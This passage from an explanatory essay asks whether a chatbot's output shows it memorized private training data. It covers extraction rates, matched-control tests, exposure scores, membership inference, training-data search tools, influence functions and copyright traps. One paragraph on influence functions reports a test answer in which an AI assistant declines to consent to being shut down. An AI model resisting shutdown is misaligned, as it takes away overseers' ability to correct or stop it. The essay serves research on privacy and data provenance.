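The person who asked about Halloran was not running an extraction experiment. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) comes closest to that situation. It measures "propensity", meaning how often a model reproduces training text when the input is not designed to make it do so.

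They used three models with fully public training data: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma with further training, mostly on Danish; and OLMo 3, with 32 billion. They tested DFM Decoder against both its Danish and its English data, which makes four combinations of model and training data. For each combination they used five kinds of input:

- **No prompt.** The model starts writing from nothing.
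- **One common word**, such as "The".
- **An everyday sentence** that volunteers had written for a public collection of example sentences.
- **A sentence close to the training data** in subject and style, but from a source the model had not trained on.
- **A real lead-in**, consisting of the first 50 tokens of a training document.

They removed any sentence of the third or fourth kind that occurred word for word in the training data. For each combination, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens from each kind of input, 200,000 in total, and checked every output against the training data. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, as a range from the lowest of the four combinations to the highest. The last column counts only matches whose first 50 tokens occur exactly once in the training data.

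| Input | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more | Outputs with such a match that occurs once |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% | 0.4–6.6% |
| One common word | 3.3–10.9% | 0.5–3.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Sentence close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 0.3–1.1% |
| Real lead-in | 9.0–13.6% | 0.4–5.1% |

Everyday sentences, probably the closest prompts here to casual chatbot use, led to a long match in fewer than one in a hundred outputs. For text that occurs only once in the training data, the kind that could be mistaken for a secret, the rate was between one in 1,000 and about one in 300. Both rates were higher for sentences closer to the training data, so a user who writes in the style of a specialist field may get memorized text more often than one who makes small talk.

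The 41.4% figure comes from OLMo 3 with no prompt. The researchers inspected 100 of these outputs, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. Across the models, long matches tended to be software licences, page templates and, for the Danish data, standard notices from old newspapers. Everyday sentences used as prompts sometimes led to Bible passages. Such text has many copies on the web, and few people would mistake it for unpublished information.

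When prompted with a passage from a real document, the model produced the next 50 tokens of that document in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases, so most of the long matches came from other documents. Someone who quotes the start of a private report to a chatbot and gets back real text may therefore be reading a standard clause from another document.

The study covers only base models, which continue a text and have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. This matters for Halloran's case because that training could change the rates in either direction. Barmina and colleagues cite earlier work on chatbots by Aerni and colleagues (2025), who found that up to 15% of the text in answers to harmless requests overlapped with web pages. That figure counts any match of 50 characters, which is only about eight or nine words.

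A birthday or a phone number is also far too short to count as a 50-token match, so a model could state a memorized birthday in every output and still score zero. The low rates for everyday sentences are evidence that models seldom output long private passages by accident, but they are much weaker evidence about how often models reveal single facts.

### What the results imply for one report

These experiments mostly concern text that was public at some point, because researchers need to check what they extract, but training works the same way on a private document. Memorization can explain a particular report only if the text was in the training data and the model retained it.

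The phone number results allow a crude estimate of how probable a memorized answer is before considering the answer itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance (an invented figure) that the newsletter with Halloran's birthday was in the training data, and that the chatbot would then give the date about 4% of the time, as the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters did with phone numbers. The probability of a memorized answer is then about 2%, close to the prior odds of 1 to 50 assumed for Halloran. The odds should be considerably higher if the date was on dozens of pages, and probably lower if it appeared once, in a newsletter that the user's question didn't resemble.

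A chatbot's failure to reproduce a document is poor evidence that the document was not in its training data. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had already recovered from ChatGPT and gave it the text leading up to the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a closely related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a lot of book text before its chat training and very little afterwards.

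A chatbot that has memorized a passage would fail this test 96.5% of the time, and one that has not memorized it would fail practically every time. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds of memorization by about 0.965, which lowers a 50% chance to 49%. With the related model, a failure would multiply the odds by 0.25 and lower a 50% chance to 20%.

Even that result would be evidence only against memorization. The document could still have been in the training data, because models memorize little of what they train on. If a model has memorized 1% of its training text, the lower limit for the largest GPT-Neo model, 99 of every 100 training passages would also fail the test.

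## When an exact match is evidence of memorization

An exact match is good evidence of memorization only if the model would have been much less likely to produce the text without training on it. A capable model can produce text that was not in its training data if the text is easy to predict or the prompt already contains it. A model may also have memorized a text that it fails to reproduce.

### Reproducing text without having memorized it

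Carlini, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) that any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if its training data included the second phrase but not the first. A high probability may therefore show only that a phrase is natural English.

The prompt can mislead in a similar way. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B Instruct could repeat about 70% of passages, whether or not they came from its training data. Someone who had tried only the training passages could have mistaken that success for memorization.

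Asking a model to "repeat after me" doesn't test memorization, because the prompt supplies the text, but less obvious procedures can have the same flaw. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt that is shorter than the text and makes the model produce it. With a prompt that short, the model seems to have to supply part of the text from memory.

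Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly modified version of this on Llama 2 13B. The search found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. He said that "you're allowed to think about the worst possible scenario" but then have to do something about it. The search found a 22-token prompt for this 23-token remark, so the remark passed the same test even though the model couldn't have memorized it. This was partly because the prompt contained several of Brunson's words. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's famous line, but passing this test doesn't show that it did.

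### The matched comparison

The remedy that Cooper and colleagues propose is to run the same procedure on matched controls, which are comparable texts that the model cannot have memorized. Their version is a conformal test, a type of statistical test that relies only on how a text ranks among the controls. It has four steps:

1. **Choose the controls.** They must be absent from the training data, and they should resemble the text in question in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable it is.
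2. **Score every text in the same way.** The score is usually the probability that the model, given the opening of a passage, continues it exactly as the original does.
3. **Calculate the p-value.** With N controls, p = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the text) / (N + 1).
4. **Compare p with a false-positive rate fixed in advance.** If p is no higher than that rate, conclude that the model memorized the text. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

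Suppose Halloran's rowing club suspects that a model trained on its members-only newsletter. The club picks a 50-token passage from an old issue and, as controls, 99 passages of the same length from issues written after the model's training data ended. It accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. If no control scores as high as the old passage, p is (1 + 0)/100, or 0.01, and the club can conclude that the model memorized the passage. If four controls score at least as high, p is 5/100, or 0.05, which is too high for the club to draw that conclusion.

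The formula works because an old passage the model never saw is just another newsletter passage, so any of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest score. The old one will come first by luck one time in a hundred, which is why 99 controls can't support a false-positive rate below 1%. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

The club has to fix the rate beforehand because it could otherwise see a p-value of 0.05 and decide that 5% had been acceptable all along. The rate also applies to each passage separately, so if the club tests 300 passages that the model never saw, it should expect about three false positives, and it would be wrong to present them as discoveries.

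Poorly chosen controls can bias the result in either direction. If the later issues quote old ones, some controls contain text the model has seen, which raises their scores and makes the test more likely to miss memorization. If the later issues are harder to predict for another reason, such as a new editor with an eccentric style, the old passage may rank first even though the model hasn't memorized it.

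### How long a match has to be

Cooper and colleagues applied this method to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 10 tokens (about seven words) or the next 50.

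| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test flags passages that the model can't have memorized. For 10-token endings, it is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so predictability alone would produce roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions, and the matches aren't enough to tell which ones. The floor at 50 tokens comes from a single control, which turned out to contain older text.

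By these figures, an exact 10-token match is about four times as likely if the passage was in the training data as if it wasn't (7.54/1.84), so it is weak evidence that the passage was there. A 50-token match is at least 18 times as likely.

Shorter matches are weaker evidence. With a single token, the model was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. A short match can be weak evidence even when the model gives it a high probability, because a model can give a probability near 100% to the next seven words of an article it has never seen. To keep false positives to 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues had to require a probability of more than 95% for a 10-token ending, but only about one in 110,000 for a 50-token ending.

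This is a problem for research that counts short matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for example, counted every matching run of at least five words when measuring how much of a book a model had reproduced, and it ran no controls on books the model had never seen. Its prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could supply some of the matching words. Cooper and colleagues argue that these choices may overstate memorization. Their criticism weakens the study's estimates of how much of each book the models reproduced, but it barely affects the evidence from the passages of more than 150 words.

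### Books and the monkey at the typewriter

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared a book from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They calculated the probability the model assigned to every 50-token passage in both books, given the 50 tokens before it. They then removed passages of the newer book that quoted older text and used the highest remaining probability as the threshold for memorization in the older book.

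The thresholds for four such pairs ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21. They are this small because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A passage reaches 10^-21 if its tokens have an average probability of about 38%, and 10^-27 if the average is about 29%. No passage of the authors' new prose scored above the threshold, so a higher score for an old passage is evidence that the model memorized it. Overlapping passages from one book are not independent samples, so this comparison, unlike the Wikipedia test, has no definite false-positive rate.

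By this standard, *The Da Vinci Code* was 68.5% memorized. The model had also memorized just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data, but its scores looked practically the same as those of Finder's new novel.

Much of this memorized text would never appear in an answer. A 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10^-21 would require about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and the model can produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%.

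Cooper and colleagues judge whether an exact match could be luck by how many attempts the model needs to produce it, compared with similar text it never saw. They are answering the objection that, because sampling is random, a model that outputs a page of a novel may just have been lucky, like a monkey that eventually types Shakespeare by hitting keys at random. To have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts, a passage needs a probability of about 3 × 10^-5 per attempt. That is at least 3 × 10^16 times the probability of any passage in Brown's new novel, apart from the quotations, so luck can't plausibly explain the difference.

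An exact match is evidence of memorization only if the text existed before the model produced it. Any long answer is very improbable as an exact string of words, so improbability alone doesn't show that the model memorized it.

### When the text was supposedly not in the training data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) challenge the inference that a text was in a model's training data because the model reproduces it exactly. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and found about 152,000 passages, each 50 tokens long, that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

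Stricter filters greatly reduced this figure. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the retrained model completed only about 1% of them. Many of the passages it still completed were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

In a second experiment, they took recent texts, including a Google blog post, and made as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced many of the tokens with random ones, and in others they changed the case of letters. Models trained briefly on these copies could often reproduce the original text, though they had never been trained on an intact copy. With one text, even the smallest model succeeded when about half the tokens in each copy were random.

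Cooper and colleagues reply that a model has seen a text if its training data contains a near-duplicate. On this view, the first experiment removed exact copies but left slightly different versions of the text in the data, so completing it was still memorization. Liu and colleagues' own results support this. They took a random selection of the passages that had survived filtering and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. They also found no case of what they call "creative generalization", in which a model produces a text without similar text or an obvious pattern to draw on.

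The two groups therefore disagree more about what it means for a text to be absent from the training data than about what models do. Cooper and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument if the question is whether a chatbot got its words from training, because a slightly altered copy in the training data is still a source.

But the objection does limit what an exact match can prove, because the match doesn't identify the document the model learned from. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports a similar problem with tests of whether a machine-learning model was trained on a particular example. The tests often flagged examples that the model had never seen but that closely resembled ones in its training data. Suppose a chatbot reproduces a paragraph from a company's confidential report. The report may have been in the training data, or the company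 may have used nearly the same paragraph in a press release. A web search for an exact sentence could miss the press release, so searching for short, distinctive phrases from it is also worthwhile.

### Phone numbers and other short secrets

A phone number is too short for any of these thresholds, but it has a useful property that a paragraph lacks, which is that anyone can list all the alternatives. *The Secret Sharer* uses this to define a measure called exposure. The true secret goes into a list with every other possible secret of the same format, ordered from the most to the least probable according to the model. Then

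exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the true secret)

In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training data of a small language model. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the trained model gave this one the highest probability. Its rank was 1, so its exposure was log2(10^9) − log2(1), or about 29.9, the maximum for this format. The second most probable number, 281265117, differed by one digit and was about one-fifteenth as probable. If the inserted number had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9.

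A high rank is hard to get by chance. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, show that if a secret is picked at random and the model never sees it, the probability that the model ranks it in the top k is at most k divided by the number of possibilities. A random nine-digit number therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000. They suggest that a news publisher could add such a number to each article and later check how a model ranks it.

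Real phone numbers are not fully random. If a model has information about where Halloran lives, it can predict her area code, which would improve the rank of her number even if the model had not memorized it. A fair test compares her number only with others in the same area. If seven digits remain, there are 10 million possible numbers and the maximum exposure is about 23.3.

The maximum exposure for a birthday is about 8.5, because there are only 365 possible dates. So if the model ranks 9 November first for Halloran, the likelihood ratio is at most 365, the figure already used to calculate the odds, and further analysis of this one ranking can't raise it. Exposure can't be calculated for an unpublished idea, because nobody can list all the ideas the model might have stated instead.

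Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a secret among its alternatives, not how likely the model is to reveal it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the measure for codes hidden in training examples, notes that a model may rank the right code first and still not produce it. In another *Secret Sharer* experiment, a model's training data included a single sentence containing a social security number. The model completed the number when the researchers supplied the first two to four digits, which a stranger wouldn't normally have.

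### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. Most tests check whether the model predicts the text unusually well. They would be useful to someone who suspects a private document leaked into training, but only if their false-positive rate is low and known.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers were wrong to judge tests for whether a text was in a model's training data by their average accuracy, which doesn't show whether a test can identify even one training text with confidence. They propose counting how many training texts a test finds when its false-positive rate is 0.1% or lower. Most earlier tests did poorly by this measure.

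A more basic difficulty, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that nobody outside the company can measure the test's false-positive rate for a large commercial model. This rate is the probability of a positive result if the model had not trained on the text. Researchers can measure it for small models by training many of them without the text and counting how often the test is wrong. They can't do this for a large commercial model because they don't know what else was in the training data and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

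Researchers have tried substitutes, but Zhang and colleagues argue that each is flawed. The most common is to run the test on texts written after the training data ended. But newer texts mention newer events, names and dates, so a test may appear to detect training data when it only detects older text. Another is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. This fails because other people quote and discuss the published version, and a model trained on their pages may predict it better than the drafts even if it never trained on the article itself.

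The matched comparison is itself a form of membership inference, and its controls are newer Wikipedia texts, a kind of control that Zhang and colleagues distrust. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their false-positive rate is only as reliable as the match between candidates and controls.

How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. A change in subject matter could easily explain why a model predicts an old passage slightly better than new ones, but it could not explain why the old passage is 10^16 times more probable. For much the same reason, Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim reproduction as sound evidence, along with random identifiers and hidden watermarks that an author adds before publishing.

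### Working from the answers alone

Most chatbot users see only the answers, not the probabilities. Tests for this situation have not worked well. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tried four of them on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to fill in a missing name, pick the original passage from a set of paraphrases, continue a passage, or rank several passages by how likely each was to come from a given source. Overall, the results were close to chance.

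The main problem was that capable models also did well on texts they hadn't seen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original passage in 91.8% of cases when the scientific paper was old enough to have been in its training data, and in 82.3% when it was too new. A correct choice is only about 1.1 times as probable for an old paper. The exact figures are uncertain because the study assumed that the models had trained on the old papers and used only about 100 passages of each kind. But current models are far better at working out such answers, which probably makes these tests even less informative.

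Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, had somewhat more success with a simple method. They gave a model the opening of a text, sampled many continuations, and measured how much these overlapped with the real ending. On one set of Wikipedia articles, the method scored 0.64 on a version of GPT-3.5, which means it would rank an article from the training data above a newer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference in dates may explain part of even this modest result, as they acknowledge.

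A score like this is too weak to settle a case alone, but an outsider can use it in a matched comparison. The rowing club could give the chatbot the opening of its old passage and of each of the 99 controls, request the same number of continuations for each, and record the longest exact match for each passage. It should switch off web search and start every request in a fresh conversation. Repeated questioning is only a rough substitute for probabilities, and a chatbot's training may stop it from reciting text it has memorized, so a failure to reproduce the old passage would mean little. If the old passage produces a match of 50 tokens and no control gets beyond eight, the club has good evidence, with a p-value of 0.01.

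The user who asked about Halloran can run a similar test on her birthday by asking the chatbot for the birthdays of 99 other club members, none of whom was born on 9 November, and counting how often it gives that date. If it does so for three of them, p is (1 + 3)/100, or 0.04, and the model tends to guess that date. If it never does, p is 0.01, and a lucky guess is harder to believe. But the controls can't distinguish memorization from recombination, because a model that inferred Halloran's birthday from two news pages would also give 9 November only for her.

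## Tools that trace an output to training text

A matched comparison can give good evidence that a model memorized a passage, but it doesn't identify the document the passage came from. To find that document, some tools search the training data for the words of an answer, and others estimate which documents made the answer more probable. An author can also plant a distinctive string in a text before publishing it and check later whether a model produces it.

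An output's source is hard to find because ordinary training keeps no record of it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, concludes that nobody can trace outputs to their sources unless the developer actively preserves that information.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a few trillion tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools rely on an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used a suffix array, which has one entry for every position in the text. The entries are sorted by the text that starts at each position, like words in a dictionary, so all occurrences of "Ines Halloran" are next to each other, with "Ines Halloran coached" before "Ines Halloran rowed". To find a phrase, the software checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats this about 40 times. The number of entries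 from the first match to the last is the number of times the phrase occurs.

The index takes up 7 bytes per token, 3.5 times the size of the text. The researchers indexed four open collections with a combined 5 trillion tokens and put a search page online. Counting how often a phrase appears in one collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text, but searches are slower, and a query of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. Its public search page covers 46 terabytes, including three releases of Common Crawl from early 2025, which make up only about 3% of the full Common Crawl archive.

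With these pages, the user has to choose a phrase to search for. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*, starts from a model's whole answer instead. The Allen Institute for AI built it for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

1. **Find the longest matches.** For each position in the answer, the software finds the longest string starting there that also occurs in the training data. A single lookup is enough, because a failed search ends at the place in the index where the text would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it. The software drops any match that lies inside a longer one, and no match can continue past the end of a sentence.
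2. **Keep the most distinctive ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Long matches and rare words produce low products.
3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each match.
4. **Merge overlaps.** It joins overlapping matches, and also excerpts from the same document.
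5. **Rank the documents.** It uses BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query, here the user's question and the model's answer, and gives rare words more weight.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps of OLMoTrace, which need the most computation, took an average of 4.46 seconds. In one example, an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted these words and listed training documents that contain them. For most of these documents, the user can also see the address of the original webpage and judge whether the page is reliable.

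### What a match or a miss shows

If an OLMo model had written "Her birthday is 9 November" about Halloran, OLMoTrace might well have highlighted the whole sentence because a page about someone else, such as a singer or a footballer, contains exactly those words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents it finds as the cause of an answer or as support for it. When they used GPT-4o to rate the top-ranked document for each conversation, only 63% were rated relevant.

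Short matches occur in any text. *Infini-gram* compared human-written documents with the Pile, after removing from the Pile any document that overlapped heavily with them. At a typical point in these documents, the preceding six tokens also appeared in that order somewhere in the Pile. OLMo's training data is about 13 times larger than the Pile, so longer matches will occur by chance.

OLMoTrace ends every match at a full stop, so a memorized paragraph appears as several matches. If these come from one document and in the same order as in the output, they are much stronger evidence of memorization than the same number of matches from unrelated pages.

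A document that gives Halloran's birthday is a plausible source, but the model may have learned the date from another page or inferred it. If 200 documents give the date, the model would probably have answered the same way had any one of them been missing from its training data.

A failed search can also mislead, because an exact search for "9 November" won't find "November 9th", and moving a space in a phone number is enough to hide it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed identifier. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it did far worse than a rival method, because each new name split the match into short fragments that many other programs share.

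Some tools also look for similar wording. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) built one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. It can run exact and approximate searches of the 1.6 terabytes of text collected to train the language model BLOOM.

### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if its training data included one more copy of a given document. In the notation of Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, slightly simplified, the influence of a document z is

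I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "9 November" after the question about Halloran. L is the model's prediction error on the document. Its gradient, ∇L, is the direction of weight change that increases this error fastest. Training on the document moves the weights roughly the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the movement in directions that would quickly make the model worse on other documents. The gradient of f then converts the change in the weights into a change in f. Dividing I(z) by the number of training documents gives the approximate effect of one extra copy.

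The calculation requires a lot of computation. For the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied, which has 52 billion parameters, the matrix H would have about 2.7 × 10^21 entries, so they had to approximate it. They also had to calculate a gradient for every document they considered, and could search only a fraction of the training data. They acknowledge that, for neural networks, influence functions are a poor match for the result of retraining the model on changed data.

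The most influential documents may contain nothing like the model's words. In one test answer, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, doesn't want its crew to leave, and the next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Influence was generally spread over many passages, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorizing a handful of them.

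Word order also had a surprisingly large effect. A training passage had significant influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. If this holds for birthdays, "Ines Halloran's birthday is 9 November" could strongly influence the answer, while "On 9 November we celebrated Ines Halloran's birthday" might barely influence it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. An infini-gram index of a similar collection needs about 1.4 terabytes, at 7 bytes per token.

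Researchers compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25 on about 5,400 facts. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of them, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer about 2.5 times as much as BM25's.

For example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may know nothing about the person and may be guessing from associations between names and nationalities. A user who knew only that the answer was correct could easily mistake such a guess for a memorized fact.

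Influence methods can miss the real source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that the documents stating each fact were the only possible source. An established method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. The keyword search method BM25 did well throughout, because the questions and the documents shared distinctive words.

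Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two features of the usual calculation. It averages over the whole document, which dilutes the effect of the few tokens that state a fact. The usual measure of error also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a fact's tokens get less weight the better the model has learned it. At a p of 0.99, a token counts for a hundredth of what it would without this factor. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

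So part of the gap Chang and colleagues found between passages that influence an answer and passages that state it may be an artefact of the method. Their extra training step doesn't settle this, because a model that has already learned a fact from a passage may gain little from seeing it again. If a passage about someone else influenced the model's answer about Halloran's birthday, that would therefore be weak evidence that no document in the training data gave the date.

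Influence methods are also far from working at the scale of commercial models. *STRIDE* (2026) introduces a much faster method, but the largest model trained from scratch in its tests had 1.38 billion parameters and was trained on 18.2 billion tokens. OLMo 2 32B Instruct was trained on about 250 times as many tokens. Some competing methods were too slow to finish even at the size *STRIDE* tested.

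### Marking a text before it is published

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps, and dictionary publishers added made-up names, to recognize copies. The equivalent for language models is a copyright trap, an invented string that an author plants in a text. Researchers also plant strings to measure memorization, such as the random number in *The Secret Sharer*, and these are usually called canaries.

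The rowing club could add a fictitious member to its newsletter, with a random nine-digit membership number. If a chatbot later gave that number in a fresh conversation with web search switched off, a lucky guess would be very unlikely, since any single guess has a one in a billion chance of being right. Recombination would also be ruled out, because the model couldn't have worked the number out from other facts. Someone might copy the newsletter to another site, so the club could put different numbers in its online and emailed editions to find out which edition had reached the model.

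If the number never appears, the club learns very little. For *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted invented strings in thousands of public-domain books and added the books to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They tested whether the model gave these strings higher probabilities than comparable strings it had never seen. The test could not detect short or medium-length strings, even with 100 copies in a book. With 1,000 copies of a 100-token string, it scored 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5.

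A thousand copies of such a string come to 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. No author would print that many copies in a book, but a website could hide them from human readers or spread them over many articles. Larger models may need fewer copies. A developer might remove exact duplicates before training, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of the same string.

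Traps have to be in the text before the developer collects it, so they are useful to a publisher who expects copying but not to someone who has already received a surprising answer.

### When the training data is closed

The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so users can't search it or calculate how much any text in it influenced an output. OLMoTrace would work for any model whose operator had the full training data and chose to offer the service.

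A developer could also build tracing into the model. *DebugLM* (2026) describes how to train a model to add a source label to its answer when the prompt contains a special token. The label identifies a dataset, because tracking individual documents would take too many resources. For Halloran's birthday, even a label that distinguished web pages from purchased records would be useful, but only the developer can train a model to provide one.

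An outsider can still search open datasets. A match shows that a page with the information existed when someone collected the data, even if the page has since gone offline. This would disprove the claim that the information was never public and make it plausible that a commercial model trained on the same page.

Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence than finding one. According to MIT Technology Review, a Hugging Face search tool that covers open datasets didn't find Yael Eiger's phone number, although it was on the web. If a search misses 61% of sources, as it would have for the book passages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, finding nothing raises the odds that the training data contains no source by a factor of only about 1.6. The available datasets also change. The maintainer of the *infini-gram* page on Hugging Face removed one version of a large collection, according to the page's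 history, so a searcher should record the date and the dataset.

Some tools for ordinary users of closed models search the live web instead of the training data. Google's Gemini app, for example, has had a "double-check" feature that highlights parts of an answer and shows similar results from Google Search. These results can help users check whether a statement is true, but they don't show where the model got it.

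For checking whether a detail came from a web search, Williams-Cook's (2026) tool in *ChatGPT Is Secretly Googling Things* may be more useful, because it shows the searches that ChatGPT and Gemini run in the background. If ChatGPT searched for "Ines Halloran rowing club" before giving her birthday, the user should read the pages that search returns before concluding that the model had memorized the date.

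## True statements worked out from public material

A search of training data can find the document behind a memorized statement but not one behind a recombined statement, because nobody has published the conclusion, only the facts it combines. For example, the two news pages that together give Halloran's birthday each look irrelevant alone. The facts can come from training, a web search or the user's own messages.

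Anyone who reads both news pages can work out the date. More often, public material makes a conclusion likely without proving it, and the model makes an informed guess. Let q be the probability that a model reasoning only from public material would give the answer. A model with access to the secret would give that answer with a probability of at most 1, so a correct answer favours access over recombination by a factor of at most 1/q. For Halloran, q may be close to 1 if the model has both pages, and the correct date is then almost no evidence of a leak. If q is one in a thousand, a correct answer could be strong evidence.

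### Undiscovered public knowledge

The information scientist Don Swanson coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains it as published knowledge that stays buried because researchers in one field are unaware of those in another. His best-known example, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. *EpiphaNet* reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

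1. A few articles about Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and that their red blood cells did not change shape easily.
2. Other articles, which didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles, reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

Swanson was not a physician, and he did no experiments to reach this hypothesis. A search for an article recommending fish oil for Raynaud's would have found nothing, although a library held all the information needed to suggest it. The suggestion could still have been wrong, because a change in the blood might not relieve the symptoms. A small clinical trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped some patients tolerate cold.

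Fish oil was one of many candidates, though it seems obvious in hindsight. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes software that listed everything linked to Raynaud's through shared terms in the medical literature. Fish oil came 1,025th when the software ranked candidates by the number of shared links, and 1,512th by a more sophisticated measure. Current language models are much better than this software at distinguishing plausible links from silly ones. But public material suggests an enormous number of conclusions, so an investigator who already knows the answer can often find pieces that seem to lead to it. Finding them shows that recombination was possible, but q may still be small.

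### The hypothesis José Penadés had not published

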